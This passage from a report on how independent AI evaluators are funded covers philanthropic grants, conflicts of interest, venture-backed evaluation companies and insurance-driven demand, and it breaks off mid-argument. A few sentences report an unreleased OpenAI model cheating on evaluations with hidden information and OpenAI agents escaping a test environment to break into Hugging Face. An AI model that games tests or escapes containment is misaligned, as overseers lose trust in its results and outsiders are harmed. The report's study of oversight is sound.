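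A central fund is also an attractive target for capture by industry or government. The AI Assessment Fund would get its start from a body that frontier developers set up, and companies would help shape its requirements. The IVO design keeps companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance and lets them give only technical advice. The clearinghouse is more exposed to politicians, because the Federation of American Scientists would place it under direct government oversight. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and left them open to partisan influence.

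Capture does more damage when funding is concentrated. An evaluator that offends one developer today can still seek work with another, but if all the money came from a single fund, offending it could mean losing its whole income. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. Mixing sources of money and dividing decisions between separate groups would offer partial protection. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes funds from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and has separate committees direct and review its research. Allowing evaluators to take grants from elsewhere would also help.

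AI evaluation differs most from Gujarat's audits in the need to match evaluators to the work. Random assignment makes sense when any qualified auditor can take the same measurements. But a team that is excellent at testing biological risks may be useless for inspecting a training run, and only two or three teams in the world may be competent to answer some questions. Developers often know which team suits a problem, and OpenAI sensibly chose Apollo to study covert subversion. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore use competitive bids instead of pure chance, license evaluators only for defined kinds of work, and allow specialists to work together under one accountable lead.

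Because there are so few specialists, no way of assigning evaluators can make them very independent of developers. Many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the people whose work they assess, according to Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), cited by Kalkar and colleagues. A fund can stop a developer from picking its favourite among three teams, but if all three trained in the same places and worry about the same risks, they may well overlook the same faults. Spending part of the fund on training evaluators from other fields would address this better than improving how existing ones are chosen.

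## Philanthropic funding of evaluators

Most of the outside evaluators that frontier developers rely on are non-profits, as CNBC notes, and METR depends almost entirely on donations. Donors can pay for work that no customer has ordered. They also influence which risks evaluators study, and some of their wealth comes from the AI industry.

### What donors pay for that customers do not

Customers have little reason to pay for evaluation methods that everyone can use, but donors may want to fund them. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for Canary, a joint project on dangerous AI capabilities. RAND (2024) said the two organisations would share their methods and tools with other researchers, which would make it easier for new evaluation organisations to start.

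Donors can also fund research that produces unwelcome findings. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers, who systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, according to METR's *Why donate?* A company that sells such tools would be unlikely to commission that trial. CRUX, a Princeton project, tests claims by Anthropic and the start-up Weco that AI can help improve itself. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Princeton AI Lab as CRUX's funders. In one CRUX study, AI agents wrote research papers, and human authors graded and rejected them. The researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, so they could not claim afterwards to have expected a result they had not predicted.

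Some questions concern several companies at once and have no obvious client. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate in ways their developers did not intend.

Clients who pay for a finished report also won't want to fund the training of new evaluators, who may produce little for months. METR used donations to hire researchers from leading PhD programmes and to give permanent jobs to some of its contractors, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

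### Grants, prizes, computing credits and purchase promises

A core grant supports an organisation as a whole. Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds benchmarks and tracks trends in AI, received $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. An evaluator with core funding can drop a failing project or assign staff to an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in without first writing a grant proposal.

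A project grant pays for one agreed piece of work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $2.74 million from the same donor for a public tracker of data centres, and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The donor knows more precisely what its money will fund, but the evaluator has less freedom to follow up a surprising result.

Prizes pay only for success. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks in its SafeBench competition, with money from Schmidt Sciences. A prize can attract people the donor has never heard of, but it favours those with another income because it doesn't cover their salaries while they work.

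Evaluators also need computing power, and Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for it in July 2026. Developers tend to give evaluators free use of their own models instead. METR receives large numbers of free tokens this way, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits to AVERI. A developer can withdraw its credits after a critical report, whereas an evaluator given money for computing can buy from any supplier.

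Finally, a donor can promise to buy a result that does not exist yet. Vaccine donors have made such promises on a large scale, so their experience is the best guide to whether evaluation donors should too.

### Main donors and recipients

The sums in the table are not directly comparable because some are grants, some are totals from several donors, and METR's $71 million is in commitments, which donors may pay over several years.

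| Date | Source of money | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Frontier developers and philanthropic partners | AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million in initial commitments | Research grants, mainly for evaluation and red-teaming |
| October 2024 | Audacious Project | METR and RAND | About $38 million, of which about $17 million for METR | Canary |
| By January 2026 | Several donors | AVERI | $7.5 million | Two years of operations, with $5.5 million still to raise |
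| Six months to August 2026 | Several donors | METR | About $71 million in commitments | Evaluations, risk assessments and incident investigations |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | General support |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Epoch AI | $451,000 | General support |

METR's funding has grown very quickly. It received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Less than a year later, it had $71 million in commitments.

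The AI Safety Fund is unusual because frontier developers provide part of the money. The Frontier Model Forum announced it in October 2023 with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists. According to Tech Policy Press, the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. Its initial commitments were small, at about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

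AVERI's money will pay directly for few evaluations. Its founder, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants it to develop standards and create demand for audits, and to run only pilot audits itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs. At that rate, the $7.5 million it had raised by launch would support the full team for about 14 months.

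According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, no single donor provides most of AVERI's money. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the investor Geoff Ralston, and current and former employees of frontier developers, but no serving executives. Two other donors have a direct interest in AVERI's success because they would gain from a larger audit market, though this does not make its research wrong. The AI Underwriting Company sells AI insurance and writes standards that auditors could check against, and Fathom, a policy non-profit, campaigns for government-licensed verification organisations.

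Epoch AI's grant is the largest clearly new gift to an evaluation organisation since September 2026, though Epoch also does a lot of other research. Developers can also fund a programme without choosing who receives the money. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, recently committed $5 million each to a $15 million programme that will help mathematicians evaluate and use AI-assisted results. The Simons Foundation, a large funder of mathematics, will manage and award the money, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The programme will not pay for safety evaluations. Anthropic's share includes computing power and access to Claude as well as cash.

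### Does donor money make METR independent?

METR has tightened its rules on donations. In 2025 its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that she was willing to accept gifts from individual employees of AI developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, a frontier AI company employee. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, apart from the free tokens. A contract with the European Union's AI Office provides a small part of its income.

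These rules prevent a developer from threatening to stop paying METR, but they do not cover donors who own part of a developer. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR had this kind of conflict of interest through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without verifying it.

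Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved shares in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes. Bass claims that the couple's philanthropic money supports METR, through the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. He argues that METR reviews Anthropic's safety and that a favourable review could make the shares more valuable.

The first step has the best support. Moskovitz says that all of his Anthropic shares are in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, while Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. The second step is less clear. METR's public list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their donors. For the last step, Bass would need evidence that someone influenced a finding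 or that METR softened one to please a donor, and the existence of the shares doesn't show either.

If the financial link exists, the incentive could be large. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. At 0.8%, the stake would be worth about $7.7 billion, and a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would reduce it by about $77 million, more than METR raised from all its donors in those six months. The donor might still prefer an honest evaluator, since the money is already committed to charity, but outsiders cannot verify this.

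David Sacks's objection is broader, because it covers METR's ties to Anthropic's staff as well as to its investors. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, and Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR's reply that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays it, but does not cover friendships, past employers or the investments of its donors. For those, METR relies on a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies.

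Some of METR's findings are critical of developers. It reported that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by using hidden information. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it has also questioned the methods in a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. A few critical findings cannot rule out bias, since a biased evaluator could criticise minor points and still approve the main conclusion. A more informative test would be for a second team, with different donors and no ties to Anthropic, to repeat part of METR's work there. Gujarat's auditors faced repeat checks of this kind, but METR's critics and defenders are mostly arguing about personal connections.

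Donors may become harder to distinguish from AI developers. Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. If the fund ever supported evaluators, METR would have to decide whether that counted as money from an AI company, and a rule against gifts from employees would not settle the question.

### Donor concentration and shared outlook

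The preliminary mapping of evaluation funders found that the same few donors recur across the field. Epoch AI, for example, lists its donations of $70,000 or more, and the stated amounts since 2022 total about $50 million. Coefficient Giving provided about $47.8 million of this, or 96%.

Such dependence can affect an organisation even if the donor never comments on its research. Epoch's managers know that no other listed donor has given even a fortieth of the $47.8 million. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch would probably have to shrink before it could find a replacement. Having several smaller donors would be safer, although a long commitment from one large donor can be safer than many grants that all expire next year.

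Epoch, too, has continued to work for developers despite receiving large donations. Since 2024 it has built a benchmark for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it prioritises projects in which it has full editorial control over publications, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors do not subsidise its clients. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that it would then have more money if AI became more important. This gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures, though it may be a sensible hedge.

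Different donors may still share the same beliefs. El Destape describes some of METR's main funders as connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems. Donors who worry about that have good reason to fund METR, but those more concerned about bias in hiring software or AI's electricity use would give elsewhere. If most large donors worry mainly about loss of control, the field may become very good at measuring that risk but remain weak on everyday harms.

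METR has critics on opposite sides. Sacks suggests that it is too close to Anthropic. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the AI safety community who fears human extinction from AI, argues that evaluation groups have ended up helping the companies they evaluate. The second objection would apply even to an honest evaluator, because a developer can use a careful outside report to reassure the public and keep building its models. More diverse donors would not prevent this, but rules about what happens after a bad result might.

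Donations also let rich companies get outside assessments for free, as Anthropic does from METR. This protects the evaluators from financial pressure, but donors are then paying for work on behalf of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Free assessments may also make a pooled fund seem less urgent, since developers can already point to independent evaluators they did not have to pay.

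### Competition with industry salaries

In 2025 Barnes said that METR was short of researchers partly because it needed more money to compete with developers' rising pay. By 2026 she was describing a different problem. METR had raised substantial funding, but she told Business Insider that it could not find enough suitable people. It had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

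At that top salary, $71 million would pay for about 141 person-years of work, before tax, computing and office costs. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, so its funding commitments could in principle support far more people than it employed. METR, at least, used to be short of money and is now short of skilled staff.

METR's high salaries are reasonable because it needs people who can follow a developer's technical arguments and find the errors in them. But hiring a researcher from UK AISI or another evaluator hardly changes total evaluation capacity, which grows only when METR hires from industry, universities or other fields. Further donations could therefore do more good if spent on training new evaluators than on helping existing organisations outbid one another.

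Competition for staff also creates conflicts of interest that no donation policy can remove. Researchers who come from a developer may still own shares they cannot sell yet, as Tech Policy Press points out. Others may hope to work for a developer later and so hesitate to embarrass it. Kahn reports that frontier companies often use lucrative offers to attract the people qualified to audit them. An evaluator could require staff to wait before joining a company they had assessed, but it would then have to pay even more to recruit them.

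### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Donors have sometimes tried to create a market by promising to buy a product that companies don't yet supply. The largest test of this idea is the advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, including $50 million from the foundation, and launched the scheme in 2009.

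Governments of poor countries could not pay much for the vaccine their children needed, so manufacturers had little reason to build enough factory capacity. Manufacturers also feared that once they had built the factories, buyers would force the price down to barely above production cost. The commitment addressed both problems with a temporary subsidy and a long-term price limit.

A manufacturer agreed to supply a certain number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to its share of the annual target of 200 million doses. Pfizer and GSK, the first companies to sign, each promised 30 million doses a year. Each one's share of the subsidy was

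(30 million ÷ 200 million) × $1.5 billion = $225 million

The donors paid this out as an extra $3.50 per dose, so each company received $7 a dose until its share ran out. The $225 million covered about 64 million doses, or roughly a fifth of the 300 million each company had promised over the decade. After that, the company had to keep supplying doses at $3.50. Donors paid nothing for vaccines that failed to meet the standard or that no eligible country wanted.

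In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that three vaccines had been developed, more than 150 million children had received one, and this had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The commitment can't be credited with all of these results, because some of the children would have been vaccinated without it. The three economists had also helped develop the idea, so they were not neutral judges of it.

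Nobody can be sure how much the commitment added, because there was no comparable group of countries without it. Kremer and his co-authors compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Poor countries caught up with the rest of the world several years sooner on pneumococcal vaccination than on rotavirus. This is useful evidence, but the two vaccines also differed in their manufacturers, supply problems and timing.

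The evidence that the commitment caused companies to invent new vaccines is much weaker. Pfizer's and GSK's products were already approved somewhere or close to approval when the scheme began. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the donors had paid too much to two companies with profitable vaccines. The Serum Institute of India did develop a cheaper vaccine, which it agreed to supply for about $2 a dose, but it only joined the scheme in 2020. The commitment probably helped companies expand production and deliver doses sooner, but it is poor evidence that a similar promise would produce an evaluation method nobody yet knows how to build.

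### Why an evaluation is harder to buy in advance

The vaccine donors could specify their product fairly precisely. A vaccine had to protect against enough of the common strains, and the World Health Organization had to approve its quality and safety. One approved dose was much like the next, and a vaccine that worked in 2010 still worked years later.

If a donor instead promised $300,000 for every "good evaluation of cyberattack risk", an evaluator could earn the money by running an easy test that missed the model's most dangerous abilities. The donor could require a published method, but no organization approves evaluation methods the way the World Health Organization approves vaccines. A test that is difficult for models in 2026 may also be useless by the time the donor has to pay. And unlike a vaccine manufacturer, an evaluator needs access to the model, which the developer can refuse.

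A narrower contract might work. The donor could promise to pay for a set of hidden hacking tasks if two separate teams with the same access to the same model got similar results. An expert panel could check that the tasks resembled real attacks and that current models did not already solve nearly all of them. Payment would not depend on whether any particular model passed.

The donor would still have to decide whose demand for the test counts towards payment. Under the vaccine scheme, countries had to ask for the vaccine, and they had good reason to prefer one that worked. If payment for a hacking test depended on developers choosing to use it, evaluators would have a reason to make the test lenient. Payment would be better tied to use by government institutes, insurers or large buyers, who need to know about the danger. A promise to buy therefore seems more suitable for shared tests and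 secure-access software, which many such users could adopt, than for a judgement about a single model.

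## Venture capital and commercial evaluation companies

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later for much more. Their money lets an evaluation company hire researchers and salespeople and build software before it has enough customers to pay for them. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC. Grants can also pay for fast growth, but an investor in Vals needs it to find customers who will pay more every year, while a donor may be willing to fund METR indefinitely.

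### What investors need in return

In August 2026 Vals raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, as Krishnan announced in *Series A* (2026). The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the investment. If its partners hope to sell their shares for five times what they paid, and buyers then value such companies at ten times annual revenue, Vals would have to be worth $2 billion and take in $200 million a year. These assumptions are illustrative, but much more modest ones would still require tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue.

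Audits of frontier developers could not bring in that much at present prices. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for auditing seven large developers starts at about $7 million a year in total, and Arena (formerly LMArena), a company that ranks models by users' votes, takes in more than that every month. A venture-funded evaluator therefore has to sell something with a far larger market, and it has little commercial reason to specialise in deep inspections, which are the scarcest kind.

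Investors also fund evaluation companies because they expect demand to develop. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, argued that no enterprise would bet its business on systems evaluated by their own creators. That claim is too strong, since many companies already use AI with little outside testing, but Arena's later sales suggest that he was right to expect paying customers.

Laws can make demand more predictable. Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Audit firms can plan around that date, though the law will cover few developers. Insurers such as the AI Underwriting Company could bring evaluation companies more customers by requiring tests before offering cover. The White House accord is a weaker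 basis for investment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that its signatories pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary and no uniform rules exist for such work.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticises evaluators for relying on laws that do not exist. It cites Apollo Research's published strategy, which assumes that regulations will require both independent audits and action when the results are worrying. Illinois has since required large developers to have independent audits. But an audit requirement does not by itself oblige developers to act on worrying results, and a developer that can ignore them has less reason to pay for a thorough audit.

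### What commercial evaluators sell

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, compares answers from different models and votes for the best. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Arena doesn't pay its users and charges developers for evaluation campaigns based on the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use.

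This business has grown quickly. LMArena (2026) said it launched its first commercial product in September 2025 and passed $30 million in annualised revenue in December. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company claimed more than $100 million in annualised revenue and investors valued it at $3.1 billion. Annualised figures project a recent period over a whole year, so Arena may not have collected $100 million. Its three announced funding rounds total $450 million, more than six times what donors committed to METR in the six months to August.

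Vals writes its tests with professionals in each field and grades the answers automatically. According to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, it keeps the test questions private so developers cannot train models on them, and publishes separate sample sets. Developers use the results to see how their models perform on real work, and other companies use them to choose a model. Krishnan says revenue has grown to eight times the total for 2025 and the number of customers has doubled. He gives no dollar amount and does not say how much of the revenue comes from developers. If both figures cover the same period, the average customer pays about four times as much as before, which may mean Vals depends more on a few large accounts.

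Software helps an evaluation company grow without hiring a researcher for every new client. Vals Smith, for example, lets customers build coding tests from their own code repositories. Other evaluators sell mainly expert labour. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said the company had been asked to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Goodfire sells expertise in how models work internally.

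Much of the venture money described as investment in AI evaluation pays for tools that companies use to test their own products. Axios (2026) reported that Braintrust, which makes such tools, raised $80 million at a valuation of $800 million. Promptfoo, whose open-source software simulates attacks on AI applications, raised $18.4 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform* (2025). A bank that tests its own chatbot with either company's software may find serious faults, but the evaluation is not independent.

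| Company | What it sells | Main users | Latest investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Comparisons of models by unpaid users | Developers and other companies | $200 million, October 2026 |
| Vals AI | Private tests of professional work; software for building tests | Developers and other companies | $40 million, August 2026 |
| Braintrust | Tools for monitoring and testing AI products | Companies that build with AI | $80 million, February 2026 |
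| Promptfoo | Tools for security testing | Companies that build with AI | $18.4 million, July 2025 |

### Repeated attempts on a leaderboard

Developers that buy Arena's services also compete on its public leaderboard. The company names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. Its customers therefore pay for information that could help them rise in its ranking.

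*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, criticised private testing and selective reporting on this leaderboard. A developer could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. This resembles shopping around for a lenient evaluator, except that the developer submits more versions to the same evaluator.

Suppose a developer submits *n* versions that are equally good. Each has a true score *μ*, but the measured score includes random error with a standard deviation of *σ*, because only a sample of users voted. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best measured score is on average

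*μ* + *σm*ₙ

where *m*ₙ is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For five versions *m*ₙ is about 1.16, and for ten it is about 1.54. If *σ* is 10 points, a developer that tests ten versions and reports the best gains about 15 points without having built a better model.

Arena could remove this advantage by discarding the earlier votes and scoring the chosen version on new ones. If the versions really differ, though, the developer could still gain by choosing the one that voters like most. This is fair if voters reward better answers, but they may also reward attractive formatting. Arena's Style Control feature shows how the ranking changes after filtering out style and formatting.

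LMArena disputed the paper's criticism. When it announced its first large investment in May 2025, it promised policies for testing every model "fairly, consistently, and with community input". But a rich developer can afford to build and test more versions of its models, even if every developer may submit as many as it likes. A published count of each developer's private attempts would let readers allow for this. Vals instead limits the number of runs on its private tests, according to *Investing in Vals* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz.

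### Quality control in a fast-growing company

Krishnan says the Vals team tripled in six months, so at least two thirds of its staff must have been new, and experienced employees had to train them while producing tests. Li and colleagues praise Vals for delivering results within hours of receiving a model. That speed is useful to a company that has to choose a model this week, but it leaves Vals little time to notice if an automatic grader is rejecting good answers.

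Evaluators also have to replace tests that have become too easy. In May 2026 Vals replaced CorpFin, a finance test, because it no longer distinguished well enough between models. Replacing a test can change the ranking even when no model has changed. According to Pearl's *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on an index run by Artificial Analysis, another evaluation company, but lost that place about a week later when the company updated the index. Such changes are not evidence of favouritism, because easy tests do need replacing, but they give evaluators power over companies that may be their customers. Evaluators could make these decisions easier to check by announcing changes in advance and publishing the old and new rankings together.

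Mistakes in security testing can harm people outside the test. Companies such as Irregular specialise in this work, which can involve letting a model attempt a realistic attack, so the evaluator must make sure that the model cannot reach real networks. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and then broke into Hugging Face. Clients cannot tell from a table of scores how well the evaluator isolated the model, so an evaluation company under pressure to grow may be tempted to save money on isolation. An accreditor could inspect those controls without repeating the test.

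### Does competition make evaluators better?

Li and colleagues argue that every market eventually needs an "independent scorekeeper" because sellers know more than buyers and want to look good. They compare Vals to auditors, product-safety laboratories and the rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The rating agencies are an unfortunate choice, given their record before 2008. Still, there is a serious argument that competition would improve evaluation, because accurate evaluators would win customers and careless ones would lose them. It depends on four premises:

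- several evaluators can do the same work;
- customers can recognise a good evaluation;
- customers prefer an accurate result to a favourable one;
- evaluators lose business when they make serious mistakes.

Several companies can already compare models on office tasks, but very few teams can inspect a training run. The commercial evaluators share investors. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Arena, Vals and Promptfoo. Its cryptocurrency arm also led a $33 million investment in Yupp, which, like Arena, asks users to compare models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Companies with a shared investor may still compete, but the investor has less to gain if one exposes another's errors.

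Customers can sometimes tell whether an evaluation is good. A law firm that picks a model because of its Vals score will soon find out whether the model can do legal research. Customers have a much harder time judging whether a test has ruled out rare and dangerous behaviour. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluation, told NPR that nobody yet knows how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results vary more when tests cover systems of several agents.

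Customers' preferences depend on why they are buying an evaluation. A law firm choosing a model wants accuracy because it will suffer if the model is bad. A developer that wants to find faults before release also needs an accurate test, but it may prefer a lenient evaluator once it needs a result to show to regulators or its own customers.

Whether a developer chooses a strict evaluator depends on what its customers know. Suppose a strict evaluator passes good models 95% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, while a lenient evaluator passes good models 100% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time. Both charge the same fee. A pass from the strict evaluator brings the developer $10 million in extra sales. If buyers know which evaluator is lenient, a pass from that evaluator brings only $6 million. If they can't tell the two apart, a pass from either brings $10 million.

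| Developer's expected gain | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, informed buyers | $9.5 million | $6 million |
| Bad model, informed buyers | $2 million | $3.6 million |
| Good model, uninformed buyers | $9.5 million | $10 million |
| Bad model, uninformed buyers | $2 million | $6 million |

If buyers are informed, the developer of the good model chooses the strict evaluator. The developer of the bad model still prefers the lenient one, but buyers can treat that choice as a warning. If buyers are uninformed, both developers choose the lenient evaluator, and the strict one goes out of business even though its work is better. More competition would then make evaluation worse.

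The need to protect its reputation gives an evaluator a good reason to avoid errors that people will discover, but is a weak protection against errors that may stay hidden for years. Arena, for example, would probably lose much of its $3.1 billion valuation if people stopped trusting its rankings. Evaluators may also feel commercial pressure to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this concern in comments to CNBC, asking whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, expects an "influx of capital" into evaluation but warns that evaluators dependent on large AI labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Repeat checks with public results would address this by letting buyers distinguish strict evaluators from lenient ones.

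### Public-benefit status, ownership limits and bans on advice

An evaluator could register as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. This would give the directors some legal cover to publish a report that lost the company a customer, but it would not force them to publish it. Usually only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so the investors who want growth would also be responsible for enforcing the purpose that limits it.

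Ownership limits would be stronger. A rule could cap the shares that a frontier developer may hold in an evaluator, and require the evaluator to disclose investors who also own part of a developer. It would also need to cover later sales, because venture funds eventually have to sell their shares, and developers are natural buyers of a company that understands their models. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI, but its investors might have preferred to accept. A ban on sales to developers would protect independence but discourage some investment, because it would exclude the buyers likely to pay most.

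Investors can also influence which tests an evaluator produces. In November 2026, Vals published a benchmark with NextLadder Ventures, one of its new investors. Leading models missed important details when they gave financial advice, according to NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026). That result is unflattering to developers, so it hardly suggests that Vals was protecting them. But readers would need to know if an investor also owned a company that sold financial advice software.

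Kalkar and colleagues' proposed ban on selling advice or repairs would be hard to apply to Arena, because detailed feedback on which answers users disliked is both an evaluation result and what a developer needs to improve its model. A ban broad enough to cover that feedback would threaten Arena's main source of income. A narrower rule could let Arena sell feedback to developers while barring it from certifying the same models for regulators or insurers.

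## Insurance as a source of demand for evaluation

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how likely the covered losses are, so it may ask for an independent test of an AI system even when no law requires one. It also has an unusually good reason to want an accurate result, because it pays if a test wrongly passes a dangerous system. But this incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers, and the worst losses from AI could be far larger.

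### How a policy can lead to a test

Suppose a company sells online shops an AI agent (a program that uses a model to act by itself) that handles refunds. The agent could send money to fraudsters or reveal shoppers' addresses, and the shops could then sue the company. The company looks for insurance, and an underwriter decides whether to insure it, at what price and on what conditions. The underwriter can require a test, offer a discount for passing one, or exclude losses caused by AI.

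The company will look for insurance only if the agent's mistakes could cost it money. If its contracts make the shops bear all losses and the courts uphold those contracts, it has little to insure. The shops might buy insurance instead, but a small shop has less power to demand a test from the agent's maker.

The underwriter also has to turn a test result into a price. A simple estimate of the cost of a year's claims is

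*N* × *f* × *c* × *S*

where *N* is the number of conversations the agent has, *f* is the share in which it fails, *c* is the share of failures that lead to a claim, and *S* is the average size of a claim. Suppose the agent has 10 million conversations and fails in 0.05% of them, which is 5,000 failures. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a claim of $50,000, the expected cost is $25,000 a year. If one in 1,000 does, it is $250,000.

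A test helps estimate only *f*, and only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test. Car insurers can estimate the other numbers from millions of past claims, but AI insurers have few claims to study. Early prices are therefore partly guesses, and better tests alone won't fix that.

Finally, companies must prefer buying insurance to going without it. Suppose half of the applicants have a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss and the other half have an 8% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $250,000, the average expected loss. The safer companies expect to lose only $100,000 a year, so many of them would go uninsured. If they all did, the insurer would have to charge the remaining companies at least $400,000.

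Suppose a $30,000 test can separate safer companies from riskier ones. A safer company could pay for the test and a $100,000 premium and still save $120,000. The test wouldn't itself make any agent safer, but it would give a riskier company a reason to fix its agent, since passing could cut its premium by $300,000 a year. This is the best commercial argument for linking insurance to evaluation.

### Why insurers care more about ordinary failures

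The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose that each year a firm faces a 5% chance of a $5 million loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss, and its policy pays up to $50 million.

| | Ordinary failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost to society | $250,000 | $10 million |
| Expected yearly cost to the insurer | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Society's yearly saving if the chance halves | $125,000 | $5 million |
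| Insurer's yearly saving if the chance halves | $125,000 | $25,000 |

If a test leads to repairs that reduce the chance of a loss by Δ*p*, society saves Δ*p* × *L*, where *L* is the size of the loss. The insurer saves only Δ*p* × min(*L*, *M*), where *M* is the policy limit. An insurer in this example would pay up to $125,000 a year to halve the ordinary risk and up to $25,000 to halve the catastrophic one, although the second reduction is worth 40 times as much to society.

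The lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000. Even if a yearly audit halved the chance of catastrophe, the insurer's saving would cover the fee only if the policy limit were at least $600 million.

The firm's own assets narrow the gap a little. If they total $500 million, the firm and its insurer could lose $550 million between them, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $9.45 billion. Halving the risk would save the two companies together $275,000 a year. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay its debts judgment-proof, and this firm is judgment-proof for nearly all of the harm it could cause.

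A leading frontier developer such as Anthropic is valuable enough that it could probably pay for a $10 billion loss without insurance. If courts would hold it responsible, it already has a stronger reason to test for such a loss than any insurer whose coverage is limited to $50 million. The gap between a firm's own losses and society's losses is widest for small firms that build on powerful models.

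Insurers may still worry about those models, because one fault could affect many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients like this firm. The catastrophic part of their policies costs it an expected $5 million a year, whether their accidents are independent or all come from one shared model. But the standard deviation of its yearly loss is very different in the two cases:

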